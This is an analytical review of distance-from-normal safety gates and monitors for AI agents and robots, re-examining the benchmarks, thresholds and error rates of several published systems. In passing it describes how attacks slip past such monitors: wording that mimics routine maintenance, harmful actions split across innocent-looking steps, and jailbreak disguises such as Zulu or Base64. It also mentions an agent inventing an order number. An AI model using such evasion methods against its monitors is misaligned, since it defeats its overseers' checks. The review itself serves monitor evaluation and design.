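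Chitan attributes 71 catches to resonance and none to drift alone. Those 71 catches also depend on distance from the role, so the count doesn't show that distance is useless. But it does raise a question about the published drift threshold of 0.40. In Chitan's diagram, the drift check comes before the resonance check, and evaluation stops at the first rejection. If the program works that way, all 71 actions passed the drift check at 0.40, and the resonance check then stopped them at some shorter distance. He never gives the resonance threshold, so nobody could rebuild the tested gate from the paper alone.

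With the 15 cases credited to a third layer, the counts add up to 167, although ILION caught only 152 attacks. Chitan explains that several layers can fire on the same action, but that can't happen if evaluation stops at the first rejection. ILION also blocked 15 benign actions, which brings its total blocks to 167, so the counts may cover all blocked actions and not just attacks. The division of credit between words and distance is therefore approximate.

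### A threshold that works backwards

Chitan also varied the drift threshold while holding the word-list threshold at 0.45. Converted from his percentages, the results are:

| Drift threshold | Attacks caught | Benign actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 152 | 15 |
| 0.52 to 0.65 | 161 | 60 |
| 0.70 | 162 | 60 |

In the table, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 54 blocks, 45 of them on benign actions, and takes the false-block rate from 7.9% to 31.6%. The published rule can't produce this result. Any action with a distance above 0.52 also has a distance above 0.50, so raising the threshold can only reduce the number of blocks or leave it unchanged. Either the program that produced the table doesn't follow the published rule, or the table is wrong. A program that compared the threshold with similarity instead of distance would behave like this, because a higher threshold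 would then block more actions.

The headline figures may still correctly count what the program did, but the formula can't be trusted to describe the gate that produced them. An operator would notice the difference at once. Chitan recommends a threshold of 0.50 or lower as the conservative choice, meaning fewer false blocks, but under his formula, lowering the threshold makes the gate stricter.

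He takes the flat results between drift thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50 as evidence that ILION can tell attacks from benign actions and that the result doesn't depend on tuning. But a threshold with no effect would also produce flat results, and by his own count the drift layer blocked nothing by itself. The word-list and resonance thresholds did the blocking, and varying the drift threshold doesn't show how much they affect the results.

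In another experiment, Chitan replaced the 21 features with a general text embedding of 384 numbers and tried 64 combinations of thresholds, each between 0.05 and 0.40. The gate caught none of the 190 attacks and blocked one benign action. He concludes that off-the-shelf similarity can't replace hand-made features for this task, however good the embedding model is. Frias's sentences about the study drug suggest he may well be right.

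This experiment is poor evidence for it, though. Those two sentences were about 0.04 apart despite differing by only one word, so a role description and a proposed action would normally be much further apart than 0.05. A gate that blocked everything beyond that distance should have blocked nearly all the scenarios, including the attacks. It caught nothing at any setting, which suggests a fault in the set-up, possibly the same reversal of similarity and distance. An AUROC would have shown whether embedding distance ranks attacks above benign actions. Chitan also tried only one embedding model, a small one.

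### The attacks that ILION misses

Chitan estimates the misses in each category from a column that he labels F1. Multiplying each figure by the number of scenarios in its category gives whole numbers that add up to exactly 152, so the column must be recall. ILION therefore missed 4 of the 44 prompt injections and 6 of the 14 destructive actions, while Chitan estimates 5 of each.

Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but 43% is the worst result in the benchmark, and the category includes the scenarios closest to actual damage, such as logic bombs (code that does damage when some later condition is met) and corrupted configuration files. Chitan explains convincingly that such attacks use the vocabulary of routine maintenance, so they look like an administrator's normal work. A gate that measures how unusual an action sounds will have trouble with them.

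Chitan acknowledges other limits. One person wrote every scenario, and he wants independent teams to attack the gate and extend the benchmark. ILION judges each action alone, so an attack split into several innocent-looking steps can pass. Catching new kinds of attack requires new word lists. At the reported rate, the gate would stop about 1 legitimate action in 13, which he considers too disruptive for heavy use unless the gate also receives information about permissions. He has released the scenarios, scripts and result files, so others could run them to settle the question of the reversed threshold.

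The test shows only that a program Chitan wrote agreed with him on 86% of 380 scenarios, which he also wrote.

### Who labelled the cases for other scores?

Five other projects reduce the decision to a single number, but only one uses a distance from a reference. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores the risk of each call to a skill, an installable package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the user's request, the skill's permissions and the agent's earlier steps. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts a language model inside the operating system to judge each tool call. Its score, ProbeLogits, is the model's logit (the raw score it gives a possible next word) for "Dangerous" minus its logit for "Safe".

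*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) presents SkillTester, which grades a skill before anyone enables it. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard measures the Mahalanobis distance from a user's prompt to familiar prompts. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses an agent's current state to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability is too low.

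| System | Who decided which cases were bad | What counted as bad | Where the test cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARS | The authors, with a formula built on action labels | A call that should be blocked | Seed cases rewritten with templates and a language model, with one attack type held back |
| ProbeLogits | The author | A tool call the author considered dangerous | 101 calls assembled by the author |
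| SkillTester | The authors, through each probe's pass condition | A failed security probe | No test of the score itself |
| AdaptiveGuard | An existing dataset for safe and unsafe prompts, and the authors for novelty | An unsafe prompt in an unfamiliar format | Prompts from that dataset, disguised in ten ways |
| ProbGuard | A simulator and written safety rules | A broken rule or a collision | Simulated drives and household tasks |

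Son's main test has 37 dangerous and 64 benign tool calls. The complete gate, which also has keyword filters and permission checks, missed 7 of the dangerous calls (19%) and blocked 9 of the benign ones (14%). Without the logit score, it caught only 10 dangerous calls instead of 30. This comparison is useful because it shows that most of the catches depended on the score. Chitan's layer counts can't show whether the same is true of distance.

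One of the misses was a command that hid every file in a website's main folder by renaming it. The wording looks like housekeeping, but running the command in that folder takes the site down. Son admits that relying on the author's own labels is a weakness and that no outside team has tried to defeat the gate.

Son's threshold is unclear because the paper describes two. In one place, Son describes a cut at zero, so that any preference for "Dangerous" leads to a block. The published procedure blocks only when the model's calibrated confidence is above 90%, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2, and logs a warning between 70% and 90%. Son calls this more lenient rule the default. A gate with a cut at zero would probably miss fewer dangerous actions and block more safe ones than the paper reports.

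Son's other tests show how much a false-block rate depends on who chooses the acceptable cases. The full gate blocked none of the 84 benign requests in a second set that Son also assembled. Son then ran the logit score alone on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a public benchmark that other researchers built to check for needless refusals. The score flagged 86% of them with the same underlying model, and 52% and 56% with two other models. The rates aren't directly comparable, because XSTest contains chat prompts instead of tool calls and Son had the model answer "Yes" or "No" instead of "Dangerous" or "Safe". Even so, a buyer could not have predicted the 86% from the 0% or the 14% alone.

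Zhang and colleagues took more care to keep their test cases separate. They put all variants of a case on the same side of the split between development and test data, and they reserved a whole type of attack, indirect prompt injection, for a second test. Their difficulty is with the labels. They had no independent judgments of how risky each call was, so they made a target:

target = 0.65 × decision + 0.35 × heuristic

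The decision is 0 for a call that should be allowed, 0.5 for one that needs review and 1 for one that should be blocked. The heuristic uses the type of attack, the context and the skill's permissions. The score under test also uses context and permissions, so the score and the target are partly based on the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the decision alone as the target, and the methods ranked in the same order, which makes this overlap less worrying.

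The score itself ranks calls only a little better than chance. On the main test, 76 of the 450 calls were high-risk. The 45 calls with the highest scores included 9 of them, compared with an average of 7.6 in a random 45. On the held-out attack type, the top 45 included 25 of the 164 high-risk calls, compared with an average of 16.4 by chance.

The score does even worse as a gate. At one setting that Zhang and colleagues chose using their validation data, it blocked no acceptable calls on the main test but caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones. A stricter setting blocked 20% of the acceptable calls in the validation data. They conclude that the score should help decide which calls a person reviews first and should supplement the older checks on a skill's permissions. Chitan's and Son's higher figures come from easier conditions, so they don't show that ILION or ProbeLogits is the better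 score.

### Tests of novelty and of probes

Yang and colleagues also report high figures, but for a different question, whether their distance can detect unfamiliar prompts. They disguised 1,050 unsafe prompts with ten known jailbreak methods, such as translating them into Zulu, encoding them in Base64 or wrapping them in a role-play. For comparison, they used 954 ordinary prompts, which counted as familiar and should not have been flagged. The distance flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%.

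Of those 954 prompts, 640 were unsafe requests in plain language. The published precision and recall imply about 33 false flags. Even if all of them fell on unsafe requests, the distance left at least 607 of the 640, or 95%, unflagged. AdaptiveGuard uses the distance only to choose material for retraining, so this isn't a fault in its design. But it does show that a deviation score can be excellent at detecting unusual prompts and still leave nearly all plainly harmful ones unflagged.

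The test also can't show whether the distance responds to attacks or just to unusual formats, because all 1,050 disguised prompts were unsafe to begin with. It included no harmless questions in Zulu or Base64. If the distance flags those just as often, a company that used it as a gate would block ordinary customers who write in Zulu.

SkillTester has no such test. It runs security probes in three groups: abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data. The score is the average of the three pass rates. A skill is labelled "Pass" only at 100, "Caution" from 80 to just below 100 and "Risky" below 80. Wang and colleagues don't weight the probes by severity, so a skill that fails most of the tests for leaking secrets can get the same label as one that fails a single probe. For example, if each group has ten probes and a skill fails six on sensitive data but passes all the others,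 its score is (100 + 100 + 40) / 3 = 80, which is still "Caution".

Wang and colleagues call their settings "a transparent starting point rather than a final calibration", and they report no error rates for the labels. They do cite work by the security company Snyk, which examined 3,984 public skills in February 2026 and confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. Running SkillTester on the skills with those payloads, and on a sample that Snyk found clean, would show how many malicious skills it labels "Pass" and how many sound ones it labels "Risky". The skills would then have been judged by people who had no part in designing the score.

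### A test in which the gate intervenes

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues come closest to measuring harm, because their tests check what happens after the monitor gives its score. The monitor describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation leads to another in 30 recorded runs of each task or traffic scene, and uses the counts to calculate the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. A simulator then shows whether the car collides or the household agent breaks a safety rule. People wrote the rules, and the monitor's facts come from those same rules, but nobody has to judge whether a particular run looked dangerous.

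In the driving tests, the monitor gave some warning before every violation in seven scenes. Both the warning time and the number of false alarms depend on the threshold. The table gives the false-alarm rate on safe drives and the warning time in the two collision scenes.

| Intervene when the chance of staying safe is below | Safe drives flagged | Warning before collision, scene 3 | Warning before collision, scene 6 |
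|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues highlight the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but at that setting the monitor also flags every safe drive, so a warning doesn't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones. At a setting of 0.3, there are no false alarms, and the warnings range from a hundredth of a second to nearly 16 seconds across the seven scenes. A third of a second before a collision is too late for most responses, so the monitor is useful in some of these scenes and close to useless in others.

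The household tests are closed-loop, and they are the only tests in these six projects in which the gate actually interrupts an agent. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. The researchers then tested four thresholds for halting the agent. Halting runs at random would also reduce unsafe behaviour, because a halted agent does nothing, so the last column gives the unsafe rate that random halting would produce at the same completion rate.

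| Threshold for halting | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs if halted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |

The figures for random halting assume that each halt comes before the run has turned out well or badly. On that assumption, the score does better than chance at every threshold, though only slightly at 0.3. The strictest setting cuts unsafe runs by 94%, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report, but the agent then finishes only one task in ten, too few for it to be much use.

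The same score worked much better when it triggered a warning. When the chance of staying safe fell below 0.9, the monitor added a warning to the agent's instructions and let it reconsider. Unsafe runs fell to 14.1%, and the agent still completed 47.7% of tasks. Halting at 0.5 led to more unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks. Tests that only compare verdicts with labels, like Chitan's or Son's, cannot show this difference because they don't measure what the agent does after a block.

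These runs still took place in a simulator, on tasks the monitor had already learned from. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs per task is well below what their statistical guarantee requires. None of the six projects compares its score with incidents recorded in a system that people were using. Two are well placed to do so, because SkillTester already operates as a public service and Yang and colleagues developed AdaptiveGuard with Transurban, a toll-road company whose assistant answers real customers.

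## Does distance from normal behaviour predict failure or harm?

In most published tests, distance from normal behaviour predicts task failure better than guessing. How much better depends heavily on the tasks, and none of the tests measured harm. The most useful test on language-model agents is by Naagarajan and Streif, who read the outcome of each run from a database instead of asking someone to label it.

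### The customer-service test

The agent, a small Llama model, served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The tasks come from tau-bench, a public benchmark in which each customer has a specific request, such as a different flight. When a conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in, so a fluent and polite conversation fails if the agent never changed the booking. The agent failed in 596 of 660 runs, and the 64 successful runs served as the reference.

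For each step, Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the agent's internal activations were from their average in the successful runs. A run's score is the largest of these distances. When they scored a successful run, they left it out of the average, because including it would pull the average towards that run and lower its score. On an earlier batch of 165 runs, skipping this precaution raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842.

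| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of internal activations | 0.787 | 0.708 to 0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652 to 0.777 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 | 0.592 to 0.750 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.564 to 0.723 |
| Tool sequences that are rare in successful runs | 0.619 | 0.565 to 0.670 |
| Distance of text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.480 to 0.624 |
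| Another language model's opinion | 0.433 | 0.358 to 0.501 |

Counting the steps alone gives about three-quarters of the activation distance's advantage over chance. The text distance is barely better than chance. Chitan's gate also caught nothing with text embeddings, but that was probably due to a fault in his set-up.

The other language model, Mistral-Small-24B, classified 99% of the runs as failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked them by the probability it assigned to failure, but this didn't help. They point out that successful and failed runs can end with the same polite hand-off to a human, so the transcript often doesn't show whether a run succeeded.

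The score ranks runs fairly well but would still make a poor gate. In the earlier batch, a threshold that flagged 10% of the successes missed 44% of the failures. Adding text distance and tool errors to the score reduced the misses to 37%. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if only 1% of runs failed, about 6% of the runs flagged by the combined score would be failures.

### Is it distance or just length?

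Failed runs tend to be longer, so a score could appear to detect failure while mostly measuring length. To check this, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, then computed the AUROC from the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The AUROC for activation distance fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its advantage over chance.

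This correction is probably too small. The number of steps predicts failure better than transcript length does, and the analysis doesn't remove its effect. A run's score is the largest distance among its steps, so a run with more steps has more chances to include an unusual one. The tests planned in advance compare activation distance with transcript length and text distance, but not with step count. The intervals for step count and activation distance overlap.

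The shop results are the best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. Failed shop runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and transcript length had an AUROC of 0.456, compared with 0.585 for step count and 0.794 for activation distance. But the 0.794 is based on only 18 successful runs. In the earlier batch of 115 shop runs, five of which succeeded, activation distance had an AUROC of 0.473.

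Naagarajan and Streif also tried the method on arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a confident wrong answer. Activation distance predicted failure better than text distance in six of seven combinations of model and task. It did better than transcript length in only four, tied in one and did worse in two. With the small Llama model on school arithmetic, length had an AUROC of 0.76 and activation distance had 0.65. Any such test therefore has to report length as a confound, much as safety benchmarks have to report general capability.

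Failures with no outward sign are the hardest for an operator to catch. To study them, Naagarajan and Streif took a different pool of runs and dropped every failure in which a tool had returned an error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. The activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720, which they call the honest headline for such failures. This is better than chance, but a monitor with that AUROC would rate a successful run as further from normal than a failed one about 38% of the time.

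### The simulated customer changes the result

Text distance did much better in the earlier batch, with an AUROC of 0.805. The main difference was that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages in that batch. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced it with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, and kept the agent's settings the same, the AUROC for text distance fell to 0.547, while the AUROC for activation distance rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

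The embedding covered only the agent's side of the conversation, so the customer's words must have affected it through the agent's replies. An operator who tests a text-based score with one simulated customer could therefore get a very different result with another, and real customers differ from both. The two batches contained only 21 and 13 successes, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of 0.26 is large enough to take seriously.

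Activation distance was also less sensitive to failed runs in the reference. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference, the AUROC of text distance fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while that of activation distance stayed at about 0.84 to 0.85. They explain that a failed run is mostly made of normal steps, which hardly move the average. This is reassuring for failures of this kind, but an agent that misbehaved at every step would move the average much more.

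### What the agent had done wrong

Most of the failed runs never took a step that made the customer's goal unreachable. Naagarajan and Streif found this by replaying each run. They first applied the correct changes to a fresh copy of the database to get the target state. Then they stopped the replay after each step and checked whether the correct actions could still produce that state. A step was decisive if they could before it but not after it.

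Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step. In the other 530, someone could still have finished the job when the agent stopped. Decisive steps occurred in 56 of the 154 airline failures but only 10 of the 442 shop failures. The AUROC of 0.787 therefore mostly measures how well distance detects an agent that stops while the job can still be finished.

A gate exists to stop actions, and here there was usually no action to stop, though giving up can still matter to the customer. The most relevant figures for a gate come from the earlier batch. Naagarajan and Streif split its 144 failures into 82 in which the agent had tried to change the database and 62 in which it gave up. Activation distance had an AUROC of 0.902 on the first group and 0.763 on the second.

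That is encouraging, but less so than it looks. Text distance did equally well with GPT-4o as the customer, at 0.938 and 0.750. Both comparisons use the same 21 successes, without leaving each one out of the reference when scoring it. Trying to change the database also doesn't necessarily do damage. In one of these runs, the agent asked to exchange items from an order number it had invented, and the system returned an error.

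Other agents fail differently. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failures by GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the benchmark and found a decisive step in 63% of the shop failures and 87% of those in a telecoms task. They had too few suitable successes there to build a stable reference, so nobody knows how well distance would detect those failures.

A gate also has to block the right step. On three sets of runs, Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the most distant step was the one labelled as decisive. It was in 12%, 31% and 53% of failures, while always choosing the last step was right in 96%, 67% and 88%. The labelling favours the last step, because when an agent gave up, the point where it stopped was labelled decisive by convention. For the 38 failures in which replay had confirmed a decisive step, the best rule based on position did no better than guessing. That is too few cases to rank the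 methods, so it remains unclear whether distance is greatest at the step a gate should block.

Scoring a run by its most unusual step can also miss harm that comes from several steps together. Marín and Chaudhary's five transfers of 4,800 dollars together evade a regulatory limit, but they would score no higher than a single transfer if the gate scored each one as normal. A detector that counts repeated tool calls would detect them, but it can miss other kinds of failure. In the customer-service test, it had an AUROC of 0.570, the lowest of the distance-free detectors built for agent runs, because agents that give up rarely repeat themselves.

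### Why distance can fail in principle

Two papers on image classifiers give reasons to doubt that a better distance or a larger model would improve the results enough. Both concern out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from, so they address only whether distance detects novelty.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance from normal behaviour often doesn't predict failure or harm, because a model learns only the features its task requires. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, where 0.5 is chance. No other distance computed from the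 same features could do much better, because those features lacked the information needed to separate dogs from cats.

Sometimes the features contain the difference, but many irrelevant ones obscure it. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features most useful for detecting a given set of novel images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the novel images to choose those combinations, and a choice that helped with one set made detection worse on others. A gate's designer would likewise need examples of harmful actions to decide which features should count, although deviation scores are attractive because they need only examples of good behaviour.

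A two-dimensional example illustrates the problem of irrelevant variation. Suppose a gate measures two uncorrelated properties of each outgoing message. The first is the size of its attachment in megabytes, which has a standard deviation of 10 in normal use. The second is a score for how badly the recipient matches the owner of the attached records, which is almost always near 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.1.

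| Message | Size, relative to average | Mismatch | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis, with 1 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recipient, large attachment | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| Wrong recipient, average attachment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |

By Euclidean distance, the misdirected message is closer to normal than the harmless one. If attachment sizes follow a bell curve, about 92% of ordinary messages are further from the average than this misdirected one. If misdirected messages have the same range of attachment sizes as ordinary ones, Euclidean distance has an AUROC of about 0.51, although the second measurement alone would separate the two groups perfectly.

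Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, prove a general result of this kind for scores based on the Euclidean distance to the nearest reference cases. They separate the directions in which normal cases vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. Let ε be the difference between normal and novel cases in the first group of directions, and let τ² limit how far cases extend, on average and squared, in the second. Then

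W₁(normal scores, novel scores) ≤ L(ε + 4τ²), with L no greater than 1.

W₁ is the average amount the scores would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If ε and τ² are both small, the two score distributions are almost the same, even if novel cases are clearly separated from normal ones in the second group of directions.

Mahalanobis distance solves the problem in the example, but it needs an accurate estimate of the mismatch's small variance. Designers often add a constant to every variance. When that constant is 1, as in the last column of the table, the harmless message again scores as more distant. Yang, Kar and colleagues show that Mahalanobis distance loses its advantage in this way when both normal and novel cases extend very little in the low-variance directions.

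They found the conditions for this in six of eight datasets, where networks trained on one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides, had nearly all their variation in the directions that separate the classes. A language model learns from far more varied material, so the same collapse may not occur in agents. But the direction of the difference matters in agents too. Naagarajan and Streif found that most of the separation between failed and successful runs lay outside the main directions in which successful runs varied. Their score divides each activation by its own standard deviation, which may partly explain why it works as well as it does.

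### Robots that drop things

Robots provide a more physical test because a failed run leaves an object in the wrong place or a task undone. Most systems in these studies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Lyu and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance between a robot's internal state and the states recorded in successful demonstrations. On 600 simulated runs of object-handling tasks, 259 of them failures, the distance separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.922. The best alternative they tested, a measure of how jerky the planned movements were, scored 0.884. On 240 runs with a real robot arm, half of them failures, the distance scored 0.912.

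The simulated result depends on the set of tasks. Lyu and colleagues collected 500 further runs on each of four sets, and tested the score separately on tasks used to fit the detectors and on held-out tasks.

| Set of tasks | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Spatial arrangements | 0.555 | 0.581 |
| Goals | 0.687 | 0.599 |
| Longer tasks | 0.641 | 0.709 |

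The 0.922 comes from the same kind of task as the first row. On the other three sets, the distance detects failures only somewhat better than chance. Detectors from other research groups also did poorly there, with a best AUROC of 0.741, so those failures may be hard to detect from internal states. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss failures whose internal states resemble those of the demonstrations.

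They also used the score as a gate on the real arm. In 20 trials near the edge of the workspace, the ungated robot triggered its protective stop, a built-in safety shutdown, every time. With the gate, 16 trials ended before the robot reached the danger region and 4 still ended in a protective stop. This is the closest any of these studies comes to preventing harm, but every trial was heading for a protective stop, so a gate that halted every run would have prevented all 20. To show that the score was useful, the test also needed runs near the edge that would have ended safely without the gate, so that halting them would count against the score.

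A related score predicts how far a candidate action deviates from what an expert would do. Using it to choose among ten candidates raised the robot's success rate from 56% to 73%. Picking one at random gave 57%, and averaging the candidates gave 66%. Choosing actions close to an expert's therefore helped the robot finish these tasks, at least where expert demonstrations were available.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared distance scores with detectors trained on both failed and successful runs. The paper's own detector learns which steps signal a failure from the outcome of each run. SAFE-MLP, by an earlier group, is a simpler trained detector. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5.

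| Robot and tasks | Mahalanobis | Cosine, nearest cases | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, familiar | 0.670 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.852 |
| OpenVLA, unfamiliar | 0.513 | 0.639 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, familiar | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.870 | 0.885 |
| π0, unfamiliar | 0.634 | 0.623 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| Real arm, cubes, unfamiliar | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.797 | 0.914 |
| Real arm, kitchen, unfamiliar | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.878 | 0.972 |

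OpenVLA and π0 are two widely used robot models, tested here in simulation. With OpenVLA, Mahalanobis distance drops to chance on unfamiliar tasks. This would be expected if the score measures novelty, because a new task looks unusual whether or not the robot is doing it properly. The trained detectors do better than the distance scores in every row, even though Park and colleagues also used examples of failures for the distance scores. In another simulated test, with unfamiliar tasks and a third robot model, the cosine score reached 0.704, close to their detector's 0.713.

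On Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, however, distance did better than a trained detector, with an AUROC of 0.842 against 0.793. They had only 21 successes to train the detector on, which they consider too few. Distance may be the better choice until there are enough labelled examples for a trained detector to outperform it.

### When the novel cases are the safe ones

A study of inspection robots shows why novelty and danger need separate measurements. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, had a four-legged robot point its camera at pressure gauges in an office and at an industrial site. They sorted the videos into successes, known failures and novel cases. In a known failure, the robot misreads a gauge, for example because something blocks the needle, and could miss a dangerous pressure. In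 a novel case, glare or blur prevents any reading. The paper describes the novel cases as not unsafe, because the robot reports no false measurement.

The unusual cases are therefore harmless, while the dangerous ones are familiar enough that the researchers can train a model on them. A gate that blocked the robot only when a video was unlike the training videos would stop it for glare but let it misread a gauge. Ho and colleagues avoid this by training one model on successes and another on known failures, and they treat a video that fits neither as novel.

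The table shows, for each score tried in this system, the share of each kind of video that the system classified correctly, with thresholds set at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores.

| Score | Novel | Known failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Error in predicting the next frame's internal representation | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Euclidean distance | 55% | 81% | 40% |
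| Cosine distance | 40% | 68% | 42% |

Ho and colleagues prefer the prediction error because they think Mahalanobis distance overfitted to their calibration videos. Their figures support that suspicion. With thresholds at the 95th and 100th percentiles, Mahalanobis distance classifies exactly 95% and 100% of both known failures and successes correctly, as one would expect if the calibration videos themselves were being scored. The test set had 37 known failures and 45 successes, and 95% of neither is a whole number of videos. Mahalanobis distance also classified these videos about nine seconds before a human observer did, though they lasted only ten seconds on average. A score that separates failures from successes so early may be picking up features of the particular video instead of the failure.

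Distance can still be a good guide to the narrower question of whether a model's forecast is reliable. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a fast neural network to imitate a slow simulator of reactor accidents. In about 4% of scenarios, the network's forecast was worse than predicting the average. The Mahalanobis distance between a forecast and the training data separated these failures from the other forecasts with an AUROC of 0.895.

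Jeong and colleagues then used the distance as a gate, trusting the network when it was low and running the full simulator otherwise. The gate accepted about 37% of 550 scenarios, roughly 200, and none of the accepted forecasts failed. About 8 would have failed if the gate had accepted scenarios at random. This is good evidence for their claim that distance shows when to distrust the network, though the slow simulator still has to run for nearly two-thirds of the scenarios. The result doesn't show whether distance predicts which accidents are dangerous, because the network can forecast a meltdown accurately.

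### What the studies counted

The tests of deviation scores described so far compare distance with three kinds of outcome, and none compares it with harm.

| Outcome | Tests of a deviation score | What counted as a bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | AdaptiveGuard, Li and colleagues, Yang, Kar and colleagues, Ho and colleagues | An unfamiliar prompt, image or viewing condition |
| Task or prediction failure | Naagarajan and Streif, Lyu and colleagues, Park and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues | A wrong database or answer, an unfinished robot task, a misread gauge, a bad forecast |
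| Policy violation | ILION | An action outside the agent's role, according to the designer |
| Harm | None | |

Some of the failures in the second row could well have been harmful. An agent that cancels the wrong flight costs somebody money, and a robot that misreads a pressure gauge might contribute to an accident. But no study recorded how much harm each failure did, so a forgotten seat change and a cancelled flight each count as one failure. A score could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.787 whether it ranks the most harmful failures highest or, if they are rare, below most of the successes.

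## How is the threshold set, and how many cases does that take?

The right threshold depends partly on how rare harmful actions are, because rarity determines how many of a gate's blocks will be mistakes. In Chitan's benchmark, where half of the actions were attacks, ILION caught 80% of the attacks and blocked 7.9% of the benign actions, so 91% of its blocks were right. Suppose a gate with the same rates were used in a company where 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Of 100,000 proposed actions, it would stop 80 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 7,900 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be right.

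If π is the base rate, r the share of harmful actions caught and f the false-block rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When harm is rare, halving the false-block rate roughly doubles precision, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% improves it by only a quarter. The false-block rate would have to fall to 0.08%, about a hundredth of ILION's, for half of the blocks in this example to be right.

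A gate may be worth having even if 99 of every 100 actions it blocks are harmless, provided that the one harmful action would do more damage than about 99 mistaken blocks combined. That is plausible for a large payment to a thief but not for a badly worded email.

### The best trade-off a score allows

A builder who wants fewer false blocks can accept more misses or look for a better decision rule. Ray uses a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to show how much a better rule can help. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability among violations divided by its probability among acceptable actions. The best rule blocks observations in descending order of this ratio until the miss rate falls to the target. If blocking every case of the next observation would push the miss rate below the target, the rule blocks a random share of those cases. No other rule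 that uses the same information can reach that miss rate with fewer false blocks.

A threshold on distance is guaranteed to be the best rule only if the likelihood ratio rises with distance. In this invented example, it doesn't:

| Distance from the reference | Share of violations | Share of acceptable actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Middle | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |
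| Far | 50% | 10% | 5 |

Attackers who imitate routine work could produce this pattern, with many violations very close to the reference. If the operator accepts a miss rate of 10%, the best rule blocks the near and far actions, allows the middle ones, and has a false-block rate of 30%. A distance threshold has to block the whole middle group before it blocks any near actions, so it reaches the same miss rate only by blocking 95% of acceptable actions.

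Extra information, such as who owns a record, can also help. Ray proves that the best rule with more information is never worse than the best rule without it, though a particular language model may use the extra information badly. The theorem assumes that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent proposes next, and this assumption failed when Ray ran agents behind a working gate.

### Why AUROC doesn't settle the matter

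Two scores with the same AUROC can suit opposite purposes. Suppose score A ranks 80% of violations above every acceptable action and scatters the other 20% at random among the acceptable actions. Score B mixes all the violations at random with the highest-scoring fifth of acceptable actions.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Violations caught if the gate blocks 5% of acceptable actions | 81% | 25% |
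| Acceptable actions blocked if the gate misses 5% of violations | 75% | 19% |

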